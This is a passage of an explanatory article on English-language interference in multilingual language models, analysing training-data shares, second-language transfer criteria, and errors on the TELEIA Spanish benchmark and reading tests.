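# English-language interference in multilingual language models: evidence from Spanish, Dutch and French

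## What English interference is and what would show it

English-language interference occurs when the patterns of English cause a multilingual language model to make an error or an unnatural choice in another language, such as Spanish. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text, most of it English. A study that gave models Spanish grammar questions from exams for foreign learners raised the question of whether this imbalance leads models to choose wrong forms, and whether their errors resemble those of people learning a second language. Models often score lower outside English, but showing that English causes their particular errors requires separate evidence.

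### How a model learns, and from which languages

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Any Spanish grammar the model learns comes from regularities in the text, since nobody gives it the rules.

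A multilingual model usually has one set of parameters for all its languages, so it can use in Spanish what it learned from English, which helps greatly with facts and arithmetic. This sharing could also make the model more likely to produce Spanish sentences that follow an English pattern and that no native speaker would write. *Language Models as Artificial Learners* (2026) gives some direct evidence for this kind of influence. It reports that in models with a first and a second language, the first is active while the model processes the second, and affects the circuitry the model uses for the second. Other researchers have looked for traces of English inside ordinary multilingual models.

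A model's dominant training language is the one with the largest share of its training text. Developers seldom publish these shares (*MEXA*, 2024), though Meta did for Llama 2 and Google did for PaLM. The PaLM figures below come from *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025), which reproduces Google's table. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the shares for newer models. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens without a prompt, ran a language-identification program on the output, and took the mix of languages it found as a guide to the mix in the training text.

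| Text | English | French | Spanish | Dutch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 77.98% | 3.25% | 2.11% | 1.04% | Developer's figures, in *Blessing of Multilinguality* |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.70% | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.12% | Developer's figures, in *MEXA* |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 74.9% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 0.8% | Estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 73.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% | Estimate by Takase and Honda |
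| Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web | 43.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.9% | Sample by Takase and Honda |

Llama 2's training text thus had about 690 times as much English as Spanish. Much of the non-English remainder is program code, so English's share of the human-language text is even higher than 89.7 percent. Takase and Honda's estimates deserve some caution. Their method ranked languages in much the same order as the published Llama 2 figures (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 means identical order), but a rank correlation does not test the size of each share. Their estimate of 92.3 percent English for Llama 3.1 is consistent with *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which puts the multilingual part of Llama 3's training data at 8 percent.

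Some developers have moved away from this pattern, but others have not. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe an open Swiss model trained on about 40 percent non-English text, drawn from more than 1,800 languages. By contrast, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that languages other than Chinese and English make up 4 percent of the training text for a trillion-parameter model. About half of that 4 percent is in Romance languages and a tenth is in Germanic ones, so Dutch, German, Swedish, Norwegian and Danish together make up about 0.4 percent of the training text.

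A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. Spanish made up 2.11 percent of PaLM's training text, or 15.7 billion tokens. *MrBERT* (2026), which presents a model for analyzing text rather than writing it, lists 524 billion tokens of Spanish, or 8.6 percent of the total. It is not obvious whether the ratio of English to Spanish or the total amount of Spanish should matter more for interference, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing models.

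### Three meanings of "English bias"

Writers use "English bias" for at least three things. The most familiar is a performance gap, meaning a lower score in one language than in another, whatever the cause. Takase and Honda gave models the same school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 solved 96.0 percent of them in English, 92.4 percent in Spanish and 80.4 percent in French. The lower French score does not show that the model misread a French sentence by applying an English rule. Each language's share of the training data does not neatly explain the gaps, since the same model solved 84.4 percent of the problems in Swahili, which is far rarer on the web than French.

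People also use the term "English bias" when a user writes in Dutch and the model replies in English. The model has failed to pick the right language, but its reply contains no Dutch that could show an English pattern.

In the third kind of problem, interference proper, the model produces or chooses text in the other language, such as Spanish, but the text is wrong or odd in a way that follows English. Only this kind bears on whether English causes the errors. A model could have any one of the three problems without the other two. For example, a model trained on little Spanish text might make many mistakes in Spanish without any of them following English.

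### Transfer in people who learn a second language

Researchers in second-language learning have studied the same problem for longer. They call a person's first language the L1 and a later one the L2. Transfer is any effect of one known language on the use of another. The labels L1 and L2 fit a language model only if the order of the languages in training, or their shares of the training text, justifies them.

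Transfer from a first language can help learners. Ortega's *Understanding Second Language Acquisition* (2009) reports that Swedish learners with only two years of English lessons used the English indefinite article correctly 86 percent of the time and the definite article 98 percent of the time. This is partly because Swedish has a similar article system. Learners whose first language has no articles start at a clear disadvantage.

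Interference, also called negative transfer, is harmful transfer. Spanish requires the definite article when speaking of things in general (*me gustan las patatas fritas*), so Spanish speakers tend to write "I like the French fries" when they mean fries in general. *Implicit Knowledge Acquisition and Potential Challenges* cites work by Ionin and Montrul in which Spanish speakers interpreted articles with English plurals as they would in Spanish, but did so less as their English improved. Treffers-Daller and Sakel (2012) note in *Why transfer is a key aspect of language use and processing* that scholars of second-language learning now mostly avoid the word "interference" because it sounds negative. For language models, it remains useful as a name for the harmful cases alone.

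Many learner errors are developmental, meaning that learners make them whatever their first language (L1). For example, learners overextend rules of the new language. Children learning English as their mother tongue say "runned", and so do adults from many backgrounds. Ortega's discussion of negation shows how easily an observer can mistake a developmental error for interference. Spanish speakers at an early stage put the English negative before the verb, as Spanish does. Norwegian children learning English also said "I not like that", although Norwegian, like English, puts the negative after the verb. The error is therefore developmental, although Spanish speakers stay at that stage for longer because of their L1.

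Collections of learner writing don't usually settle the matter either. Acharya, Liebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus* that annotators typically record what kind of error a learner made but not why. Their own collection includes the cause. For example, when a Vietnamese student writes "experiment" for "experience", they label the error as both a wrong word and interference, because one Vietnamese word can translate as either English word.

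### Jarvis's three tests, restated for models

Scott Jarvis (2000), in *Methodological rigor in the study of transfer*, argued that conflicting claims about first-language (L1) influence came largely from the lack of a common standard of proof. He proposed that every study consider at least three effects: similarity among learners with the same L1, difference between learners with different L1s, and similarity between how learners use their L1 and how they use the new language. He applied all three to the English word choices of Finns whose L1 was either Finnish or Swedish, and found a subtle but demonstrable L1 influence. Researchers have since adapted his criteria to other settings. Treffers-Daller and Sakel describe a study of Brussels French, where speakers use Dutch-looking expressions such as *chercher après* ("to search for"). Almost all of these expressions also appear in older French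 sources, but they are much more frequent in Brussels than in varieties of French without a Germanic neighbor, and this difference is the evidence for Dutch influence.

For models, similarity within a group means that models with the same dominant training language make the same error. This condition is the easiest to meet and the least informative, because developers use much the same web text. English-dominant models may share an error because they were trained on the same bad Spanish, or because that feature of Spanish is hard for any learner.

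Difference between groups means that models with a dominant training language other than English do not make the error. If English-dominant models leave the article out of *me gustan las patatas fritas*, a French-dominant model is a better comparison than a Chinese-dominant one. French requires the article in the same place (*j'aime les frites*), whereas Chinese has no articles, so a Chinese-dominant model might make the same error for reasons unrelated to English. Models dominated by a language other than English are hard to find ready-made. Takase and Honda estimate that even LLM-jp-3, a Japanese project's model, generates 63.4 percent English and 36.4 percent Japanese. Researchers who want a clean contrast therefore often train small models of their own. A monolingual control, trained only on the target language, is a valuable baseline for a multilingual model. If a Spanish-only model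 makes the same error as the multilingual one, English text in the training mix is not needed to explain it.

Finally, the error must match how the dominant language works. A missing article in Spanish fits, because English uses no article in "I like French fries". A wrong grammatical gender on *patatas* does not copy an English gender, because English nouns have none. The model should also handle the English construction correctly, because it is unlikely to carry over a pattern it has not learned. Errors should also be more common where Spanish and English differ. If a model makes just as many errors where the two languages agree, it is probably weak in Spanish generally.

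Translated text complicates even a study that passes all three tests. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, distinguish calques from translationese. A calque is an expression copied word for word from another language, such as "I play of the cello", which follows the French *je joue du violoncelle*. Translationese is the set of statistical traces that distinguish translated text from text first written in the language, such as too many connecting words, even though each is natural on its own. If much of the Spanish in the training text is translated from English, a model can pick up English-like patterns from Spanish pages. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not separate this route from the direct influence of English text. A monolingual control does not fully remove the problem, since its Spanish may include the same translations.

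### Two ways to test a model's choice

In a multiple-choice test, the model receives a question with several options and picks one, usually by its letter. The wrong options are called distractors. The score measures only how often the model is right, so evidence of interference has to come from which distractors it picks. If a model gets 90 four-option questions wrong, and each question has one distractor modeled on English, it would pick that distractor about 30 times if its errors were spread evenly. Picking it 60 times would suggest interference, but the English-like option might also be the most tempting one for everybody. A monolingual control or a group of human learners would help to settle that.

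The language of the instructions also matters. In *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024) discuss a test that presents exam questions and answer options in African languages but gives the instructions in English. They argue that this mixture also measures whether the model can follow English instructions and cope with an unnatural switch of language. A study of interference has another reason to avoid the mixture, because the English in the prompt might itself push the model toward English patterns.

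The other method uses a minimal pair, a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one detail. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the tester multiplies these to get the probability of the sentence, without asking the model a question. The table shows this for one pair, using invented numbers and treating each word as one token.

| Word | *Me gustan las patatas fritas* (correct) | *Me gustan patatas fritas* (article missing) |
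|---|---|---|
| Me | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| gustan | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| las | 0.5 | (absent) |
| patatas | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| fritas | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.0000008 | 0.00000008 |

The correct sentence is ten times as probable, so the model passes. If the probability of *las* falls to 0.1 and that of *patatas* directly after *gustan* rises to 0.005, the products become 0.00000016 with the article and 0.0000004 without it. The sentence without the article is now two and a half times as probable, so the model fails.

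Raw products have a flaw. Each additional word multiplies the total by a number below one, so longer sentences tend to lose, and so do sentences with rare words. Nakai and colleagues correct for both with a score called SLOR:

SLOR(S) = (log p(S) − log p_uni(S)) / |S|

Here p(S) is the probability that the model gives the sentence, p_uni(S) is the product of the general frequencies of its words, and |S| is its length in tokens. Suppose those frequencies, also invented, are 0.01 for *me*, 0.0001 for *gustan*, 0.02 for *las* and 0.00001 each for *patatas* and *fritas*. With logarithms to base 10, the passing model scores 2.32 for the correct sentence and 2.23 for the other. The failing model scores 2.18 and 2.40. The first model still passes and the second still fails, but the first model's tenfold lead is now narrow because *las* is a common word and adds little to the average.

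Minimal pairs need no instructions, so they avoid the problem with English prompts. However, they require access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell models as a service often withhold. They also measure only how a model ranks two given sentences. A model that ranks a pair wrongly may never write the bad sentence, because it could produce a different wording altogether.

Failing a pair doesn't by itself show English influence, because a model may have trouble with the construction in any language. To check for this, Nakai and colleagues also test the reverse of each contrast in English. Alongside *je joue du violoncelle* and the English-patterned *je joue le violoncelle*, they score "I play the cello" against the French-patterned "I play of the cello". A model that gets the English pair right and the French pair wrong has made the kind of error that English influence would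 predict, so it is worth comparing with models that have a different dominant language.

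## Spanish grammar questions from exams for foreign learners

Exams for people learning Spanish concentrate on the points that learners most often get wrong, such as the choice between *ser* and *estar*, the two Spanish verbs for "to be". *Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language* (Mayor-Rocher, Melero and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on questions of this kind. The models made mistakes that are common among English-speaking students, and the researchers suggested that English, the dominant training language, might be the cause. That may be right, but the test can't show it, because the researchers designed the wrong options around learners' frequent mistakes. A model that guessed at random would also have made those mistakes.

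### The test and its three parts

The test, called TELEIA, has 100 multiple-choice questions, which specialists in Spanish wrote in the spring of 2024. Each of its three parts imitates an existing exam.

The 30 grammar questions follow the AVE, an online placement test from the Instituto Cervantes, the Spanish government's institute for teaching Spanish. Each question is a short text with one or two gaps. Of the 30 questions in the AVE's own grammar section, 16 are on verbs, 7 on pronouns, 3 on prepositions and 4 on adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions.

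Another 34 questions cover word formation and meaning. They follow the PCE, an exam that students from outside the regular Spanish school system take to enter university. One asks whether *vertebral*, *estomacal* and *dorsal* come from nouns, from adjectives or are foreign words (they come from nouns). The last 36 questions test reading.

The grammar part bears most on interference. A native speaker fills the gap in *¿Dónde ___ la fiesta?* ("Where is the party?") without thinking, but may not know that *médico*, *profesor* and *carpintero* are "co-hyponyms", meaning words that fall under the same broader term. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues similarly say that the PCE tests Spanish as a linguist sees it, whereas they expect that any native speaker of average education could score 100 percent on the grammar part. They did not give the test to any native speakers or learners to confirm this.

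According to the dataset's documentation, *Spanish Language Benchmark for Artificial Intelligence Models (TELEIA)*, grammar questions have four options and questions on word formation and meaning have three, so guessing would score 25 percent on grammar and 33.3 percent on the rest. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the test that says every question has four options, but the published examples from the word-formation part have three.

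### Scores on grammar and word formation

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The other six were open models, which anyone can download, with 6 to 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Google's Gemma, the French company Mistral's 7B model, the Chinese company 01.AI's Yi, and Occiglot, from a European project that aims to serve the main European languages.

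The table gives each model's correct answers, and in brackets the score adjusted for guessing. The adjustment is the one that Grandury and colleagues use for their public ranking of models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician:

adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

It gives 0 percent to a model that does no better than guessing and 100 percent to a perfect one.

| Model | Grammar, of 30 | Word formation and meaning, of 34 |
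|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24, or 80% (73%) | 27, or 79% (69%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 22, or 73.3% (64%) | 22, or 65% (47%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 15, or 50% (33%) | 24, or 71% (56%) |
| Occiglot 7B | 13, or 43.3% (24%) | 15, or 44% (16%) |
| Yi 6B | 12, or 40% (20%) | 22, or 65% (47%) |
| Gemma 7B | 11, or 36.7% (16%) | 19, or 56% (34%) |
| Mistral 7B | 10, or 33.3% (11%) | 17, or 50% (25%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 7, or 23.3% (−2%) | 11, or 32% (−1%) |

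Llama 2 did no better than guessing on either part. Mistral did little better on grammar, since random guessing would get 10 or more of the 30 questions right about one time in five. If a model is only guessing, its wrong answers are more or less random, and it makes little sense to ask which language caused them.

The scores are also imprecise, with only 30 questions. GPT-4's 80 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 63 to 90 percent. GPT-3.5 got 15 questions right on the original AVE and 22 on the imitation, although the two are supposed to be equally hard. Most of the other models scored about the same on both.

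Mayor-Rocher and colleagues conclude that models are better at Spanish comprehension than at Spanish grammar, and they attribute this to grammar depending more on the particular language. The comparison with reading supports this conclusion. The comparison with word formation is less clear, because after the adjustment GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Occiglot all did somewhat better on grammar than on word formation.

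The word-formation part offers little evidence about English. All eight models correctly identified the meaning of *ser alguien de pocas palabras* ("to be a person of few words"). They all failed a question about two invented words, *cafedemia* (from *café* and *pandemia*) and *cafexicación* (from *café* and *intoxicación*), but English also forms words by blending, so interference from English seems an unlikely cause. Knowledge of English should help most directly in identifying *email*, *chat* and *bot* as foreign words, which GPT-4 and Llama 3 did well and Llama 2 did not.

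### Seven wrong sentences compared with English

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues illustrate the models' grammar errors with seven ungrammatical sentences that result from choosing the wrong options. They say that many could be literal translations from English, but do not go through them one by one. The comparison below, which is not theirs, considers whether following English would lead to the particular error in each sentence.

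| Wrong sentence | Correct form | English equivalent | Does English predict the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fui meses sin ir a clase* | *Llevo meses* | "I went months without going to class" | Yes |
| *No creo que las cosas son como tú piensas* | *sean* | "I don't think things are the way you think" | Yes |
| *Hará mal tiempo, pero no creo que lloverá* | *llueva* | "The weather will be bad, but I don't think it will rain" | Yes |
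| *Sigues a aprender a tocar la guitarra* | *aprendiendo* | "You continue to learn" or "you keep learning to play the guitar" | Only with "continue to" |
| *La conferencia está en el salón de actos* | *es* | "The lecture is in the assembly hall" | No, though English gives no help |
| *Ha ganado el primero premio* | *primer* | "He has won first prize" | No |
| *¿Dónde hay la fiesta?* | *es* | "Where is the party?" | No |

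*Fui meses sin ir* is the best candidate for interference. In English, people can "go months without" doing something, but Spanish does not use *ir* this way. The usual verb is *llevar*, literally "to carry", which an English speaker would be unlikely to think of.

The next two sentences have the right verb in the wrong form. After *no creo que* ("I don't think that"), Spanish normally requires the subjunctive, a set of verb forms for things the speaker doubts, wants or has feelings about. English uses the ordinary form here, so "are" leads to *son* and "will rain" leads to *lloverá*. The errors could also have other causes. The ordinary forms are much more frequent in Spanish, so a model that has learned Spanish poorly from any mixture of languages might prefer them. In the second sentence, a model might simply repeat the future tense of *hará*. A French-dominant model would again be a useful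 comparison, because French normally uses the subjunctive in the same place (*je ne crois pas que les choses soient*).

*Sigues a aprender* matches "you continue to learn" word for word if *a* stands for "to", but "you keep learning" would give the correct *sigues aprendiendo*. French and Italian fit the error better than English, since both put a preposition like *a* after "continue" (*tu continues à apprendre*, *continui a imparare*). A learner could also make the error without influence from another language, because many Spanish verbs take *a* before another verb, such as *empezar a* ("to begin to"), and the learner could extend that pattern to *seguir*.

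The error in *La conferencia está en el salón de actos* probably also comes from overextending a Spanish rule. Spanish uses *estar* to say where a person or thing is (*el libro está en la mesa*, "the book is on the table") but *ser* to say where an event takes place. Someone who has learned that *estar* is the verb for location will apply it to a lecture. English uses "to be" for both, which doesn't help an English speaker notice the distinction but gives them no reason to choose *estar* over *ser*.

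English has even less to do with the last two. *Primero* loses its final vowel before a masculine noun, while the English "first" never changes. A learner who says *el primero premio* has used the dictionary form, with the regular masculine ending found in *el segundo premio* ("the second prize"). *¿Dónde hay la fiesta?* doesn't follow an English pattern either, because *hay* means "there is" and "Where is there the party?" is also ungrammatical.

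Interference from English therefore predicts three of the seven errors, is consistent with a fourth and does not predict the other three. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues picked these sentences as examples, so the count doesn't show how common each kind of error was.

*Fui meses sin ir* is the best example of English interference, but the published question weakens it. Each option fills both gaps in this exchange: *¿Sigues ___ a tocar la guitarra? No, ___ meses sin ir a clase.* *Fui* appears only with *en clase*, so a model that picked it also accepted *¿Sigues en clase a tocar la guitarra?*, which English does not explain. *Sigues a aprender* comes from a different option, which puts *tengo* in the second gap. The list therefore presents half of each option as a separate error, although a model may have chosen either option because of its other half.

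### Hard questions where English would have helped

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues also list the types of grammar question that at most three of the eight models answered correctly. This list is a better guide to English interference than the seven sentences, because errors caused by English should occur mostly where Spanish and English differ.

Many of the hard questions test points where Spanish differs from English, including the subjunctive, *ser* and *estar* with events, shortened adjectives such as *primer*, and fixed prepositions such as the *de* in *estar de pie* ("to be standing"). Others test past tenses that work much the same way in both languages. Examples are the contrast between *has estado alguna vez* ("have you ever been") and *la semana pasada vi* ("last week I saw"), and the one within *ya había terminado cuando llamaron* ("I had already finished when they called"). In each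 case a word-for-word translation from English gives the correct Spanish tense, so models that relied on English should have done well on these questions.

The same is true of *sigues aprendiendo*, if "keep learning" is the English model. But English has no separate form for the imperfect *estaba* in *estaba sola y oí* ("I was alone and heard"), so its contrast with the preterite *oí* should be hard for an English speaker. The list groups all of these past tenses into one type, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the models did worse on the contrasts that English lacks.

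At least one question with a wrong answer that closely follows English does not seem to have been especially hard. It asks what someone likes to do at weekends, and the wrong answer is *gusto ir al cine*, which copies "I like going to the cinema" by making the speaker the subject of the verb. The correct *me gusta* makes the activity the subject. Questions about *gustar* do not appear among the hardest types, which suggests that most models avoided the wrong answer.

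### Wrong options built from learners' mistakes

When Mayor-Rocher and colleagues wrote the four options for each grammar question, they considered the most frequent grammatical mistakes of foreign learners of Spanish. This is sensible in an exam, because an option that nobody would choose does not help separate strong students from weak ones. But the researchers then treated the resemblance between the models' errors and learners' errors as a finding. If the wrong options are learners' mistakes, any wrong option a model picks will match a learner's mistake, whatever caused the error.

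Llama 2 answered seven of the 30 grammar questions correctly and 23 incorrectly. Random guessing among the four options would get seven or eight right on average. Nearly all of the wrong answers it produced would look like a student's mistakes, and some would look like those of an English-speaking student.

A test of interference needs wrong options that point to different causes. For example, a question could ask for the missing preposition in *Se enamoró ___ una médica* ("He fell in love with a doctor"), where the correct word is *de*. The wrong options could be *con*, which copies the English "with"; *en*, which copies German, where people fall in love "in" someone; and *a*, which Spanish uses with *querer* ("to love"). A model under English influence should choose *con* in clearly more than a third of its errors, and a German-dominant model should favor *en*. If both models favor *a*,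 the error comes from Spanish. TELEIA's options may include some contrasts like this by accident, but nobody designed them to test interference.

The format adds a further limit, as Mayor-Rocher and colleagues point out. For the seven wrong sentences, the models only chose among isolated words, which usually had the right meaning but the wrong form for the sentence. A model that picks *primero* from a list might still write *el primer premio* in its own text because that phrase is so common.

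### Questions with more than one right answer

Some answers scored as errors are correct. In the published version, the question about the prize reads *Ha ganado el ___ premio en la competición* and offers *segundo*, *primero*, *uno* and *primer*. The answer key accepts only *primer*, but *segundo* also fits the sentence, since *el segundo premio* means "second prize".

Another question begins *Me extraña que no me haya llamado* ("I'm surprised he hasn't called me") and asks whether something has happened to him. The answer key gives *¿Le habrá ocurrido algo?*, where the future tense expresses a guess. One option marked wrong is *¿Le ha ocurrido algo?*, which is also correct and more directly matches "Has something happened to him?" A model that chose it would lose a point for a good Spanish sentence, and a researcher looking for English influence might count the choice as interference. A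 third question has a misprint, *la rodillas* for *las rodillas* ("the knees"), in a sentence that tests whether the verb should be singular or plural.

Grandury and colleagues print a description of TELEIA that includes neither these faults nor any other known errors. They note that the TELEIA team released an adapted version of the test and kept the original private, so the public questions may differ in places from those used to produce the scores. But the public options produce several of the seven wrong sentences exactly, so the two versions must be similar. Two faulty questions out of 30 could lower a model's score by up to 6.7 percentage points. GPT-4 made only six errors, so the two questions might matter a lot for that model.

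Regional variation makes it even harder to defend a single correct answer. Martínez, Mayor-Rocher and colleagues (2025), in *Spanish is not just one*, built a separate dataset to test whether models can tell varieties of Spanish apart, because vocabulary, word forms and sentence structure vary considerably between regions. In the guitar question, for example, one option includes *Tengo meses sin ir a clase*, which is wrong in Spain but normal in Mexico and much of Central America. That option is still wrong everywhere because of its first half, *sigues a aprender*, but a model trained on a lot of Mexican text might choose it for a reason unrelated to English.

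### No comparison by dominant language

Jarvis's second test asks whether models with a different dominant language avoid the error. The eight models allow some comparison of this kind. Yi's developers trained it on Chinese as well as English. Occiglot is more useful, because its developers started from Mistral 7B and trained it on another 112 billion tokens, of which Grandury and colleagues list 58.2 billion as Spanish. Occiglot is thus nearly the same model as Mistral, but with much more Spanish training. If English had led Mistral to choose English-like options, the extra Spanish should have weakened that influence, and Occiglot's remaining errors should look less English.

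Mayor-Rocher and colleagues report only how many questions each model got right. Occiglot answered three more grammar questions correctly than Mistral on each of TELEIA and the original AVE, but did slightly worse on word formation. More Spanish text may have helped with grammar, but it would be expected to help whether Mistral's errors came from English or just from too little Spanish. The researchers observe that Llama 3 and Occiglot, the two open models whose developers explicitly mentioned Spanish training text, also had the best grammar scores among the open models, which is consistent with either explanation.

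None of the eight models was a monolingual control. The researchers base their claim that the models' errors resemble those of English speakers on a 1999 study of Spanish written by English speakers. They also do not compare the models with learners who have another first language, so they can't rule out that the errors are developmental.

They compare the models' Spanish with their English, using the average scores of five open models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on English tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

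| Model | "TELEIA" score in the comparison | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 23.91% |
| Yi 6B | 40% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.6% | 12.67% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 12.83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.3% | 9.4% |

The TELEIA column repeats only the grammar scores, although it is labeled as if it covered the whole test. The totals for all 100 questions are 71 for Llama 3, 58 each for Yi and Gemma, 55 for Mistral and 38 for Llama 2. The models rank in roughly the same order either way, so the mislabeling has little effect on the comparison.

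Mayor-Rocher and colleagues take the match as a hint that understanding English well helps a model understand Spanish. With only five models, the match could equally mean that better-trained models do better at everything. Even if English helps overall, it could still interfere with particular constructions, and comparing total scores would not show this.

The researchers mainly conclude that the primary training language "may interfere with choosing the correct answer". Their evidence supports this cautious claim, but not their stronger statement elsewhere that models "tend to make the same mistakes as English-speaking students".

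### What the published answers could still show

The comparison by dominant language is still possible, because the team has published the models' answers. The record, *Leaderboard Spanish Language Benchmark for Artificial Intelligence Models (TELEIA)* (2026), has one spreadsheet for each part of the test, with a sheet for each model. Each row gives the question, the options, the correct answer, the full prompt and the model's reply, in full and as a single letter, so anyone can see which wrong option a model picked.

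A researcher could first label each wrong option in the grammar part as English-like, as following some other language, or as neither. Several people should do this without seeing the models' answers, since it is easy to find an English source for an error after seeing it. The researcher would also need to exclude the questions with two right answers. They could then calculate the share of each model's errors that fall on English-like options and compare it with the share that random guessing would produce. Finally, they could compare Mistral with Occiglot.

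The main obstacle is the small number of errors. The eight models made 126 errors in total on the grammar part, but the most important comparison, between Mistral and Occiglot, rests on only 20 and 17. If Mistral had picked the English-like option in 12 of its 20 errors and Occiglot in 6 of its 17, the rates would be 60 percent and 35 percent, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Mistral was also close to guessing, so many of its errors may have no particular cause. The files could be enough to detect or rule out a very strong English effect, but probably not to detect a moderate one.

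### Newer models

The team updated the record in January 2026, but the published answers still cover only the original eight models. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues tested newer versions of Llama and Gemma, but only on the reading part.

Grandury and colleagues ran TELEIA on 50 open models, most of them with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples, then measured which option it assigned the highest probability. They combine the results with those from other Spanish datasets, 22 in all, on subjects that include law, medicine and mathematics. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 57.2 across these datasets, against 52.2 for Salamandra, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. About 16 percent of Salamandra's training text is in Spanish, far more than in a typical English-dominant model. A larger share of Spanish evidently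 does not guarantee a higher score in Spanish, but these averages do not show how well a model handles verb forms or prepositions.

Other recent exams in Spanish mostly test reading. IberLEF, a yearly evaluation campaign for language technology in Spanish and related languages, ran a 2025 competition called PROFE that used real exams from the Instituto Cervantes. The best system answered 95.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, according to ODESIA's *PROFE 2025 language proficiency evaluation multiple choice* (2025). In PROFE's gap-filling exercise, systems have to put missing pieces of text back in the right place, which depends more on following the argument than on grammar. IberLEF kept PROFE's three kinds of exercise for the 2026 competition.

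Model size is another reason to interpret the 2024 results cautiously. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* compared models in Spanish and English on questions from Spanish university entrance exams. The gap between the languages was negligible for the best models but reached 37 percent for smaller ones. Six of the eight models in the TELEIA study were small, so their weak grammar may reflect their size as much as the languages they were trained on. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored much better, which is consistent with this explanation. A large English-dominant model can evidently learn most of this grammar.

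Running the grammar part on a current model presents two problems. The public questions and answers have been online since July 2024, so a newer model may have seen them in training. The TELEIA team kept its original version private partly to check for this. A strong model may also make too few errors to study. GPT-4 made only six, and if a newer model misses one or two questions out of 30, its wrong answers won't form a pattern. A useful successor test would need several hundred harder questions, with some wrong options that follow English and some that follow other languages.

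## Reading comprehension in Spanish, Dutch and French

The eight models that did poorly on TELEIA's grammar questions, averaging 47.5 percent correct, averaged 79.2 percent on its reading questions. A model can misjudge a Spanish construction and still find the right answer in a text, so most reading questions are poor tests for English interference. Ambiguous sentences that Spanish and English readers tend to interpret differently are more useful, because researchers can check which readers a model resembles.

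### Reading scores on TELEIA

TELEIA's 36 reading questions imitate SIELE, an exam that certifies proficiency in Spanish. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues ran the models on both.

| Model | SIELE | TELEIA reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Occiglot 7B | 66.7% | 77.8% |
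| Yi 6B | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| Average | 71.9% | 79.2% |

TELEIA's version was easier for most of the weaker models, but even the SIELE average is far above their grammar score. Reading questions have three options and grammar questions have four, but the difference remains after adjusting for guessing, with the models averaging 69 percent on reading and 30 percent on grammar. In later runs, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 94.4 percent on the reading questions and Llama 3.1 got all 36 right.

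Mayor-Rocher and colleagues suggest that the skill of finding information in a text, unlike grammar, carries over from one language to another, which would be helpful transfer. Developers probably trained the models on questions about a given text, and the models could use that training in Spanish even if most of the examples were in English. *MultiWikiQA* (2025), a reading test in more than 300 languages, gives some indirect support. A Mistral model scored 73.3 percent in Asturian and 71.3 percent in Aragonese, two small languages closely related to Spanish, but only 21.2 percent in Amharic. Models see little Asturian in training, so they probably read it largely through Spanish and other Romance languages. Amharic's low score may reflect its distance from better-known languages, but Amharic also has its own script, which could contribute.

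The format of the questions matters too. In a grammar question, the options often mean nearly the same thing and only one is grammatically correct. A model that treats *no creo que llueva* and the incorrect *no creo que lloverá* as equivalent loses a grammar point, even though it has correctly interpreted the sentence as "I don't think it will rain". In a reading question, the options state different facts, so small grammatical errors rarely affect the answer.

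### Three hard questions

Six of the eight models failed each of four reading questions. Three of these questions illustrate how hard it is to attribute a reading error to interference from English.

In one text, a person recalls thinking as a child that a cathedral was the biggest building they had ever seen, and continues: *Ya de adulto, he regresado y no me ha parecido tan grande* ("As an adult I went back, and it didn't seem so big to me"). The question is who changed their mind about the cathedral. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered correctly. Five of the other six models chose the same wrong person, whose interview also mentions a cathedral.

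Spanish leaves out the subject of *ha parecido*, where English needs "it". A model that relied on English might therefore have trouble working out what didn't seem so big. But an English reader would also have to connect "it" to the cathedral in the previous sentence. The models may instead have matched the word "cathedral" to the wrong interview. A researcher could test whether the missing subject caused the error by adding it (*la catedral no me ha parecido tan grande*) and checking whether the models still chose the wrong person.

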